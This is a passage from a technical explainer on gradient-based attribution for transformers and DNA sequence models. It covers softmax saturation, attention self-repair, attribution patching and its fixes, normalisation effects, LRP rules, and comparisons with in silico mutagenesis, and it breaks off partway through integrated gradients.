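Let $g_j = \partial S / \partial s_j$ be the rate at which the target score $S$ would rise if position $j$ got more weight and the other weights stayed the same. In practice they can't stay the same, because raising $a_j$ raises $s_j$ and lowers every other weight:

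$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1 - s_j), \qquad \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j} = -s_j s_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

The chain rule adds up these effects. Since $1 - s_j$ is the sum of the other weights, the result simplifies to the form that Edin and colleagues use:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1 - s_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k \neq j} s_j s_k\, g_k = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

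This gradient is close to zero in two situations. If one position has almost all the weight, every product $s_j s_k$ is tiny. If several positions share the weight but have the same effect on the output, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are tiny.

### Attention on a single position

*LASER* (Duvvuri and Dhillon, 2025) points out that with only two positions, the softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Suppose the scores are 10 and 0, the values are 1 and 0, and the target is the head's output. The first position has a weight of 0.99995, so the output is almost 1. If its score fell to −10, the output would drop almost to 0. But the slope at the current score is only 0.000045, so multiplying it by the change of −20 predicts a drop of only 0.0009.

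Gradient-times-input still credits the attended token for its content, because the derivative of the head's output with respect to that token's value is the attention weight, which is almost 1. But it gives almost no credit for directing the attention. In the prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", the second "Michael" indicates that the answer is the other name. If a head copies "Jessica" with a weight near 1, "Jessica" gets credit through its value, but the second "Michael" gets almost none for directing attention to "Jessica".

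Duvvuri and Dhillon studied training, where small gradients slow learning. In a language model with 2.2 billion parameters, they found about 80% of attention weights were below 0.001 and about 20% were below 0.0000001. The gradient of a score can't exceed its weight times the largest difference between the $g$ values, so most scores in this model had very small gradients. A small gradient doesn't necessarily understate a score's importance. If a head ignores a token and would still ignore it after any relevant change to the prompt, a gradient of zero is correct.

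### Attention on several similar positions

Now suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. For the first score, the formula gives

$$0.5 \times \big[\,0.5\,(1 - 1) + 0\,(1 - 0)\,\big] = 0$$

and the second score also has a gradient of zero. If we remove either of these positions from the softmax, its weight moves to the other one, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. If we remove both, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

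A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but scores of 10, 10 and 0 come close:

| Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 0) | (0.49999, 0.49999, 0.00002) | 0.99998 |
| (−10, 10, 0) | (0.00000, 0.99995, 0.00005) | 0.99995 |
| (−10, −10, 0) | (0.00005, 0.00005, 0.99991) | 0.00009 |

Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair*. It is the same kind of redundancy as in the two-input network from Shrikumar's group, where either input alone was enough, and occluding single scores fails for the same reason. The positions only need the same $g$, so their values can differ in any way that doesn't affect the target score.

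To find out how common this is, they searched the attention of several language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They ranked every attention weight by $s_j g_j$, then kept the sets of weights (one set per head and position) that had at least one weight in the top 1% and at least two weights above 0.01. They counted a set as self-repair if the $g$ values at the positions with weights above 0.01 were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below 10% of the mean. Every input had cases of self-repair, averaging 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset.

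These numbers are hard to interpret as a rate. A model with 16 layers of 32 heads computes about 172,000 sets of weights for a prompt of 336 tokens, and Edin and colleagues don't report how many sets passed the earlier filters. They chose the thresholds to get a countable number of cases, and a looser limit on the standard deviation adds cases with weaker self-repair. The criterion also excludes weights below 0.01. In a prompt of a thousand tokens, these can add up to a large total and keep the gradient from vanishing.

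But they also tested the flagged cases directly by removing the two largest scores separately and then together. Removing both consistently had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. This is good evidence that self-repair happens in ordinary prompts, even if its share of all attention remains unclear.

### Attribution patching

Researchers who study the inside of a model often want to score components, such as heads or neurons, rather than tokens. In the standard experiment, *activation patching*, they run the model on one prompt, replace a single internal activation with its value on a second prompt, and measure how the output changes. This takes a lot of compute because each activation needs its own forward pass. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

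*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $n(x)$ is an activation on the original prompt and $n(x')$ is its value on the second prompt, the estimate is

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial S}{\partial n}$$

This is the same first-order approximation, with a real prompt as the reference, so it also fails when the function isn't close to linear between the two values.

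In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these estimates with true patching effects in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On a pair of prompts asking for the countries of Barcelona and Beijing, attribution patching in the largest model ranked many important activations far too low, especially queries and keys. Patching many of the missed queries and keys changed the attention weights substantially, which suggests that the softmax had saturated. Values were not affected by this problem because a head's output is linear in its values.

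Their repair avoids taking a derivative through the softmax. For a patched query, they recompute the attention weights exactly, then use the gradient only for everything that comes after them:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{query}} = \sum_k \big(s_k^{\text{patched}} - s_k\big)\, g_k$$

For a patched key, they use the same formula and sum the result over all the positions whose queries read that key. Recomputing a whole softmax for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But patching the key at position $t$ changes only one score per query, so the other weights keep their proportions and only the new weight at $t$ is needed:

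$$s_t^{\text{patched}} = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{s_t}{1 - s_t} + \Delta a_t\right)$$

Here $\Delta a_t$ is the change in the score. Each other weight is then multiplied by $(1 - s_t^{\text{patched}})/(1 - s_t)$. With this shortcut, repairing all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The toy heads above show what the repair can recover. In each row, the patch lowers the affected scores from 10 to −10.

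| Patch | True change | Attribution patching | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attended position, query or key | −0.9999 | −0.0009 | −0.9999 |
| Two similar positions, query | −0.9999 | −0.0005 | −0.9999 |
| Two similar positions, one key | −0.00002 | −0.0002 | −0.00002 |

A query affects every attention score, so the repaired estimate captures its effect even when two positions hold the same content. Because a key affects only the score at its own position, patching just one of the two matching keys changes almost nothing. The repaired estimate for that key is correct, but it doesn't show that the head depends on the two keys together.

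The repair recovered many of the queries and keys that the estimate had missed in Pythia-12B, but it covers only the softmax directly after the patched activation. If the effect of a query in an early layer passes through saturated attention in a later layer, the estimate still relies on the flat slope there. This limitation also makes the repair hard to use for token scores, because a token's embedding affects the attention in every layer.

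### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues found a second way that attribution patching can miss an important activation, even when the function isn't flat. An activation can affect the output directly, through the skip connections, and indirectly, through later layers. If these effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one can bring the estimated total close to zero.

For example, suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

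Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the activation's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.1. The result is 0.53, which is still too small but is about five times the original estimate and may be enough to get the activation onto the list for exact patching.

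To check that cancellation was the cause, they computed the ratio of direct to total effect for the three neurons that GradDrop had improved most. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between two indirect effects.

Cancellation also depends heavily on the prompt. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many pairs of prompts, and for attention in that setting the AtP* paper recommends the softmax repair without GradDrop. For neurons it recommends ordinary attribution patching, because a neuron's activation, measured after its activation function, doesn't feed directly into another nonlinearity.

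### Changing the backward pass

Edin and colleagues instead leave the forward pass alone and change three of the backpropagation rules, in a method called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM).

One adjustment raises the softmax temperature by dividing the attention scores by 2 and recomputing the weights before computing the gradient. This spreads the weight more evenly, so positions with different content get more of it and the differences $g_j - g_k$ no longer all vanish. With scores of 10, 10 and 0, the weight on the third position rises from 0.00002 to 0.0034, and the gradient of each of the first two scores rises about 150 times, from 0.00001 to 0.0017. The larger gradient still predicts a change of only −0.07 when both scores fall to −10, while the true change is about −1.

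**Frozen normalisation.** They treat the number by which a normalisation layer divides its input as a constant.

The method halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations, to avoid the double counting that turned 180 into 360 in the earlier example. This applies to the products of queries and keys, attention weights and values, and the two branches of a gated feed-forward layer.

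They found the temperature adjustment by experiment rather than derivation, and chose a temperature of 2 based on results for one model on two datasets. In the self-repair cases, the adjusted gradients matched the effect of removing two scores together more closely than ordinary gradients did.

Their main test was the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which evaluates methods for finding circuits. A method scores every connection between components. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections and replaces the activations on all the others with those from a different prompt. It then measures how much of the difference between the correct and incorrect logits the circuit $\mathcal{C}$ preserves:

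$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $\mathcal{N}$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every connection replaced. The metric CPR is the average of $f$ over circuits of different sizes, so higher is better. CMD is the average distance between $f$ and 1, so lower is better. The table gives averages over 11 task-model pairs, with models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B.

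| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM has a clear lead on CPR and ties for the best CMD. A CPR of 2.13 means that the circuits produced, on average, more than twice the full network's logit difference. A circuit can do this by keeping the connections that favour the correct answer and dropping those that oppose it. The high CPR is good evidence that GIM separates helpful connections from harmful ones, but it doesn't show that the circuits behave more like the original model. CMD is the metric that measures closeness to the full network, and GIM showed no advantage on it. Edin and colleagues fairly object that CMD ignores the sign of the scores and penalises a method for correctly finding harmful connections.

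Exact patching, which tests every connection one at a time, is too slow for the larger models, but the benchmark includes results for three combinations of model and task. Exact patching scored slightly higher than GIM on GPT-2 (2.30 against 2.24) but much lower on the two Qwen-2.5 tasks (1.21 against 2.02 and 0.85 against 2.47). An approximation can score higher than the exact measurement because the benchmark removes many connections at once, whereas exact patching measures the effect of removing each one alone.

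Edin and colleagues doubt that the joint effect is always the right thing to estimate. They say the right choice depends on whether the change of interest would affect several interacting scores or only one. Suppose a prompt states the same fact twice. Deleting the first statement may change nothing, so a method that gives it half the credit would mislead someone who wants to know the effect of that deletion. But a score of zero for both statements would mislead someone who wants to know what the model's answer relies on.

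It is hard to tell which scores in later layers a change in an early layer will affect, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. They assume that every change affects all the interacting scores, and call this naive. They also think dividing by two is too coarse. A component may feed mainly into the query and hardly into the key, in which case there is little double counting to correct.

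### Zero scores without a plateau

Normalisation layers control the size of activations. *Layer normalisation* subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. A common variant, RMS normalisation, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both cases, multiplying the vector by a positive number leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero.

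If multiplying one token's embedding by any number close to 1 doesn't change the target score, that token's gradient-times-input score is exactly zero, however important the token is. This follows from Euler's theorem with a degree of 0.

Gradient-times-input can be zero even when no activation is flat. For example, if a token has the embedding (3, 4), and the model divides it by its length, 5, and outputs the first number, the output is 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and its length, 0.16, gives the token a nonzero gradient saliency. But gradient-times-input gives the token a score of zero, because the gradient is perpendicular to the embedding and the products 0.384 and −0.384 cancel.

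The next table compares three ways of replacing this vector. It shows the ordinary gradient and the prediction if we hold the divisor at 5.

| New vector | True change in output | Ordinary gradient | Divisor held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| (−3, 4) | −1.2 | −0.77 | −1.2 |
| (3, 0) | +0.4 | +0.38 | 0 |

Holding the divisor constant works perfectly in the first two rows. (In the first, the constant $\epsilon$ makes the normalised zero vector zero.) It also works when we swap a vector for another of the same length. Kramár and colleagues therefore expect it to improve attribution patching for large components, whose patched and original activations usually have similar lengths. But in the last row, removing the second number makes the divisor smaller, which amplifies the first number. Holding the divisor constant misses this amplification, which is a real effect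 of the network.

Whether a transformer meets the exact condition depends on what happens to an embedding before its first normalisation:

- **BLOOM**, an open multilingual model from 2022, normalises each word embedding immediately and adds no position vector to it. Everything later in the network uses the normalised version, so the condition holds except for $\epsilon$.
- **BERT** adds a position vector and a segment vector to the word embedding and normalises the sum. The condition holds if the input cells are the sum. If they are the word embedding alone, rescaling it changes its share of the sum, so the score is only close to zero when the word embedding is much longer than the vectors added to it.
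- **GPT-2, Llama and Qwen** normalise the input to each layer, but skip connections carry the original embedding past it. Rescaling the embedding changes its share of the total once a layer has added its output, so these models only approach the condition. The change is small if the embedding is much longer than what the layers add, or much shorter, and greatest when the two are of similar length.
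- **The original transformer** of 2017 sends embeddings into the first attention layer without normalising them. Longer embeddings produce larger attention scores and so different weights, which means that the condition fails.

The models in the third group normalise the last position's vector just before computing the logits. That vector is the sum of its token's embedding and every layer's output, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Multiplying each part of the sum by the gradient therefore gives positive and negative contributions that add up to almost zero, whatever the logit is.

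Ali and colleagues worked out how much of the total survives layer normalisation. If $R(x_i)$ and $R(y_i)$ are the gradient-times-input scores before and after the layer, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)} \sum_i R(y_i)$$

BERT uses an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-12}$, so with a variance of 0.001, about a billionth of the total remains. Rounding errors can easily exceed that, so rankings based on the derivative at BERT's summed embeddings may reflect numerical noise. A simple precaution is to take the derivative just after the first normalisation, although BERT's later normalisation layers cause losses of their own.

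### Rules that conserve the total

Ali and colleagues wanted a backward pass that keeps the total the same from layer to layer, a property known in LRP as *conservation*. Besides normalisation, they identified attention as a place where gradient-times-input breaks this rule. A head's content already accounts for its whole output. Gradient-times-input then adds credit for the attention scores, and counts it twice because each score is the product of a query and a key. The excess is

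$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}_s(a, g) = 2 \sum_j s_j\, a_j\, (g_j - \bar{g})$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average of the $g$ values, weighted by attention. This excess disappears when one position has all the weight, or when all the attended positions have the same $g$. A saturated head therefore conserves the total perfectly, precisely because its queries and keys get no credit. So a total that adds up is no sign that the attention has received the credit it deserves.

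Their solution is to treat both the attention weights and the normalisation divisors as constants, then compute gradient-times-input as usual. In code, this only requires blocking gradients through those two quantities. They tested each change separately on nine datasets of text, images and molecules. Starting from an empty input, they restored the highest-scoring parts first and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. A higher average means a better ranking.

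| Method | Average over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.535 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.728 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.737 |
| Constant divisors | 0.777 |
| Both | 0.783 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the normalisation layers. Holding only the attention weights constant helped little on average, and made the ranking slightly worse on the IMDB film reviews (0.911 against 0.920). This rule gives queries and keys no credit, so the result doesn't prove that attention matters less. A token whose only role is to direct attention would still score zero, as Mamba's gates did under a similar rule.

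Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, propagate relevance back to the queries and keys. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, their method splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors, the attention weights and the values. It then passes the weights' share back through the softmax with a rule equivalent to gradient-times-input for that layer. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the method as the input times a gradient with modified rules, which takes one backward pass.

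The softmax rule gives each attention score a relevance of

$$R(a_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, a_j\, s_j\, (g_j - \bar{g})$$

This is half the score times its ordinary gradient, so it is near zero in both of the flat cases above. AttnLRP can assign relevance to a query or key when attention is spread over positions with different content, but not when the softmax has saturated. Edin and colleagues try to fix the saturated case with their higher temperature, while keeping AttnLRP's halving of products.

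Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and found it more faithful than the alternatives. That result is compatible with the flat softmax rule because a token can still get credit for its content, and because AttnLRP also corrects errors unrelated to saturation.

*Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP methods for transformers also lose credit by ignoring the positional encoding, which represents where each token is. Some heads attend by position, for example always to the previous token. If the backward pass gives position no credit, the credit doesn't add up to the model's output, and the heatmap can't show that a word's location mattered.

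## How well do the methods work on DNA sequence models?

Gradient scores are easier to check on DNA than on text, where a token has tens of thousands of possible replacements and deleting it can leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. DNA has only four letters, so each position allows three replacements, all of which give valid sequences. A researcher can run every single-letter change through the model and compare the results with the gradient. Researchers can also easily generate random DNA, plant known patterns in it and train a network on a task that depends on those patterns, so they know the right answer in advance.

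Most of the networks discussed here are sequence-to-function models, which take a stretch of DNA as input and predict an experimental measurement, such as how active a gene is in a certain type of cell. These measurements depend heavily on *motifs*, short DNA patterns where proteins called transcription factors bind and turn genes up or down. Biologists use attribution mainly to find the motifs a model has learned and to predict the effects of mutations.

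### The cost of testing every letter

*In silico mutagenesis* replaces each letter in turn with each of the three alternatives and records the change in the target score:

$$M_{t,b} = S(x_{t \to b}) - S(x)$$

Here $x_{t \to b}$ is the sequence with letter $b$ at position $t$. For a sequence of length $L$, mutagenesis needs $3L$ forward passes plus one for the original, or 601 passes for 200 letters. Gradient methods need one forward and one backward pass. AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model, reads about a million letters. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scores a mutation in less than a second on one GPU. At one second each, testing every mutation in a single input would take about five weeks.

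In *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) compared how long mutagenesis and a gradient-based estimate took on ten sequences at a time.

| Sequence length | Mutagenesis | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 3.29 s | 0.13 s |
| 1,000 | 22.41 s | 0.15 s |
| 5,000 | 238.41 s | 0.23 s |
| 20,000 | 6,126.65 s | 0.75 s |

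The fastISM algorithm (Nair and colleagues, 2020) gets exact results faster in convolutional networks, which combine nearby positions layer by layer. One changed letter affects only a limited range of positions in the intermediate layers, so fastISM recomputes only those, which can make it ten times faster or more. For networks with many outputs, it is also much faster than backpropagation, which needs a separate backward pass for each output. The shortcut is much less useful in transformers because attention lets a changed letter affect every position at once.

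### The arbitrary offset in one-hot gradients

With a one-hot input, gradient-times-input returns only the derivative for the letter present. That number is partly arbitrary, as we saw when shifting a linear model's weights and constant term changed a score but none of the predictions. The same can happen in any network, because the four cells at a position always add up to 1. We can add a term to the target score:

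$$\tilde{S}(x) = S(x) + \sum_t c_t \Big(\sum_i x_{t,i} - 1\Big)$$

The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so $\tilde{S}$ and $S$ make identical predictions. But all four derivatives of $\tilde{S}$ at position $t$ are larger than those of $S$ by $c_t$. The training data contain only real sequences, so they can't determine this offset.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove the offset by subtracting the mean of the four derivatives:

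$$g^{\text{corrected}}_{t,i} = g_{t,i} - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_j g_{t,j}$$

The DNA position in the earlier example has the letter A and derivatives of 0.1, −0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 for A, C, G and T. Their mean is 0.2, so the corrected values are −0.1, −0.5, 0.6 and 0. The score for A changes from 0.1 to −0.1. We got the same score from a reference input of 0.25 in each cell, because the two calculations are identical.

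Inputs whose four cells add up to 1 lie on a flat surface, and the correction, which subtracts the mean, removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to that surface. Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the surface in convolutional networks. The last column of the table gives the share we would expect if the gradients pointed in random directions in four dimensions.

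| Angle greater than | Share of positions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 20–40% | 39% |
| 45° | 10–20% | 18% |
| 60° | 5–15% | 6% |

At 60°, three-quarters of the gradient's squared length is in the meaningless direction. These figures are close to what chance would produce, so training seems to do little to keep the offset small, although Majdandzic and colleagues conclude that the learned functions mostly align with the surface. They found that larger random starting weights made the problem worse.

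To test the correction, they trained four convolutional networks, 50 times each, on synthetic sequences with planted motifs. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the true motif positions, for both plain gradients and methods such as integrated gradients. The maps they show from networks trained on real data are weaker evidence, because for several of these networks they chose sequences that had large angles and showed a compelling improvement. Such choices are common enough that the full title of *Position* (2026) calls for genomics to "move beyond anecdotal evaluation" of interpretability methods.

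The correction is worth using because it takes almost no computation, but it can't recover credit lost to saturation. If all four derivatives are zero, their mean is also zero, so subtracting it changes nothing.

### From gradients to mutations

Replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ changes one cell from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The first-order estimate of a mutation's effect is therefore

$$M_{t,b} \approx g_{t,b} - g_{t,a}$$

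Any common offset cancels. In the example, changing A to C, G or T should change the output by −0.4, 0.7 or 0.1.

Biologists often score the letter present by averaging the effects over all four letters, counting the present letter's own effect as zero, and reversing the sign. Here the average is 0.1, so the score is −0.1, which matches the corrected gradient. Sasse and colleagues showed that the two always match for the linear estimate, so the corrected gradient approximates how much the output would fall, on average, if the letter mutated.

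This estimate can fail for a simple motif detector. Suppose a unit detects a six-letter motif by counting the matching letters, subtracting 4.5, and limiting the result to between 0 and 1.

| Matching letters | Output | Lose a match: estimate | Lose a match: true change | Gain a match: estimate | Gain a match: true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
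| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The perfect match has saturated the unit, so its letters get a gradient score of zero, while the letters of the imperfect match get twice the score they should. When four letters match, the gradient also misses the mutation that would switch the unit on. Mutagenesis scores all of these cases correctly. But if the sequence contained two perfect copies and either was enough, mutating one letter would change nothing, so mutagenesis would miss both copies too.

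### Planted motifs

In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues tested the first version of DeepLIFT, which replaces derivatives with differences from a reference, on simulated 200-letter DNA sequences. Positive sequences contained both of the patterns GATA and CAGATG, and negative sequences contained one or two copies of only one of them. A convolutional network distinguished the two classes with an AUROC of 0.907. In the plotted scores, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, but gradient-times-input missed GATA.

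This shows that the failure can happen in a trained network, but the paper gave no miss rate. Redundancy may also have contributed, since GATA appears by chance in about half of random 200-letter sequences. A chance copy could reduce the planted copy's effect on the network's output.

In a more thorough experiment in 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two real transcription factors, GATA1 and TAL1, into each 200-letter sequence. The background letters A, C, G and T had probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks: to detect GATA1, to detect TAL1, and to detect both together.

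They drew the copies from statistical models of each motif, so some were closer matches than others. They measured the strength of a match by its log-odds score, which compares how likely the motif model and the random background are to produce that stretch of DNA. They took the five best matches in each test sequence and compared each match's strength with the total attribution it received.

Gradient-times-input scores jumped at a log-odds of about 7 and hardly increased for stronger matches, so the method could give far too much credit to weak matches such as CAGTTG, which differs by one letter from TAL1's CAGATG. This is the same threshold problem as in the earlier ReLU with a bias of −10. The arbitrary offset can't explain it, because the reference for gradient-times-input was the background letter frequencies, which add up to 1.

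On the task that required both motifs, gradient-times-input sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, even when both motifs were present. Integrated gradients and the simplest version of DeepLIFT did the same, although both were designed to handle saturation. A network that detects whether two motifs are both present may compute something like the smaller of two signals, $\min(i_1, i_2)$. At $(5, 3)$ the output is 3 and the slope with respect to $i_1$ is zero, but removing $i_1$ would reduce the output to 0. Averaging the slope along a straight path from $(0, 0)$, as integrated gradients does, still gives zero because $i_1$ is the larger signal along the whole path. Only a version of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately found every strong TAL1 match without also crediting TAL1 on the GATA1 task.

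### Agreement with full mutagenesis

Planted motifs show whether a method finds the right letters, but a network trained on real DNA may depend on much subtler patterns. Sasse and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict from 251 letters of DNA how accessible that region is to proteins in 81 types of mouse immune cell. They compared the linear estimate with full mutagenesis on 9,158 regions from a chromosome held out of training.

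The average correlation was 0.70, and 87% of the profiles had a correlation of at least 0.6. This is good enough to find many of the important motifs, but a correlation of 0.70 means the linear estimate accounts for only about half of the variation in the mutation effects.

For comparison, mutagenesis results from two training runs of the same network had a correlation of only 0.58. Sasse and colleagues therefore argue that the error of the linear estimate is within the uncertainty of the networks. This is a fair argument when the goal is to learn about biology, since no single training run is authoritative. It is less relevant to explaining why one particular network made a prediction, because another network's behaviour doesn't affect that explanation.

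Saturation doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement. In an example region, the inconsistent motifs appeared only in the linear estimate, whereas saturation would have made the linear estimate miss motifs that mutagenesis found. Agreement also tended to be slightly better in regions with high predicted accessibility, where we might expect a saturated output to make it worse. However, both methods consider one mutation at a time, so this comparison can't show how often both miss redundant motifs. Sasse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and compare it to gene knockouts, where the loss of one gene may have little effect because a related gene compensates.

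The agreement between the two methods changed during training. The table shows this agreement after different numbers of passes through the training data, along with the correlation between the network's predictions and the real measurements on unseen DNA.

| Training passes | Agreement with mutagenesis | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

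Sasse and colleagues suggest that the network first learned simple linear effects and then interactions between letters, which improved its predictions but made the linear estimate worse. Consistent with this, a network trained on 5% of the data and one trained with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights small, both agreed better with mutagenesis (0.82 for AdamW) but predicted less accurately. Close agreement may therefore mean only that a network has learned little. Network design also matters, since using ReLUs throughout lowered the agreement to 0.61 without making the predictions worse.

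### What genomic models use now

Researchers generally treat mutagenesis as the standard and use gradients when mutagenesis would take too long. The review *Transformer models in genomics* describes mutagenesis as the closest match to what experimenters mean by a mutation's effect, but says it requires a lot of computation for whole genomes. *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* (2026) warns that gradients may be uninformative in saturated regions, and that attributions can differ between training runs even when the predictions are similar.

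With large models, researchers often compromise by running mutagenesis on only a small part of the input, which is practical when they already know which part to examine. Avsec and colleagues use it to explain AlphaGenome's predictions around particular mutations, in one case over a window of 20 letters. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* (2026) applies it to AlphaGenome over 170 letters, which requires only 510 mutations.

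Gradients are more useful for searching a long input, for example to find *enhancers*, stretches of DNA that can increase a gene's activity from far away. Avsec and colleagues added a score based on AlphaGenome's input gradient to an existing model for matching enhancers to genes, and tested the combined model on data from experiments that had silenced enhancers in cells. It outperformed earlier models at every distance between enhancer and gene. This shows that the gradient contains useful information about regions, but not that the scores of individual letters are right.

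Other groups still use plain gradients. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* (2026) computes them over 49,152 letters around each of 15 genes, where full mutagenesis would take about 147,000 passes per gene. Linder, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) built Borzoi, described in *Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence*, to predict gene activity in different tissues. Sasse and colleagues also cite it as an example of work that uses gradient-times-input to save time. *CREsted*, a 2026 toolkit for modelling enhancers, offers integrated gradients as well as methods based on changing the sequence.

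Gradients save compute only when there is a single target score. *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* (2026) replaces all the likely binding sites of chosen transcription factors with random DNA. It avoids gradient methods partly because they would have to combine the predictions along the sequence into one number, which loses information about where the effect occurs. Replacing many sites at once can also detect redundant motifs that single-letter changes miss.

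The main article on AlphaGenome gives no figure for how closely the model's gradients agree with mutagenesis, and the 0.70 from a network with 251-letter inputs may not apply to a model that reads a million letters. One of the article's examples shows why a linear estimate could fail. In some leukaemias, a small insertion near the cancer gene *TAL1* creates a new binding site. In mutagenesis of the original sequence, no single-letter change within 40 letters of the insertion site affected the predicted activity of *TAL1*. After the insertion, both the new site and a second motif nearby affected it. A motif like the second one can have no effect in one sequence and a large effect in another, so neither a gradient nor single-letter mutagenesis on the original sequence would find it.

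Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, directly compared gradients with mutating the input in DNA language models, which learn to predict each letter from the letters around it. They changed one letter at a time and measured how the predictions at other positions changed. This identified almost perfectly which letters pair up in the folded structures of 172 yeast transfer RNAs. Gradients gave a weaker signal, both there and for the matching ends of introns, the stretches that cells cut out of RNA. Gradients didn't save computation either. Each forward pass gives the predictions at every position, so $3L + 1$ passes measure the effect of every letter on every other, whereas gradients need a separate backward pass for each prediction.

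## Which methods recover the credit that the local gradient misses?

Mutating one letter at a time can find a motif that has saturated a detector, but it misses two motifs that are each enough on their own. Finding those takes a method that also uses the network's behaviour away from the actual input. The small network from Shrikumar's group makes a good test:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - i_1 - i_2)$$

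The output is 1 at $(1, 1)$ and 0 at the reference $(0, 0)$, yet gradient-times-input and occlusion both give each input a score of zero. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give each input 0.5.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies by the distance that each cell has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,i} = (x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i}) \int_0^1 g_{t,i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

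In the test network, the line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The sum inside the ReLU is $1 - 2\alpha$, so the output rises with a slope of 1 in each input until $\alpha = 0.5$ and is flat after that. Each input has an average slope of 0.5 and moves by 1, so it scores 0.5.

To prove completeness, let $\phi(\alpha) = S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the target score along the line. By the chain rule,

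$$\phi'(\alpha) = \sum_{t,i} (x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i})\, g_{t,i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $\phi(1) - \phi(0)$, which is $S(x) - S(x')$, on the left and the sum of all the integrated gradients scores on the right. Kinks in a ReLU network normally don't affect this result, because the line crosses them at isolated points.

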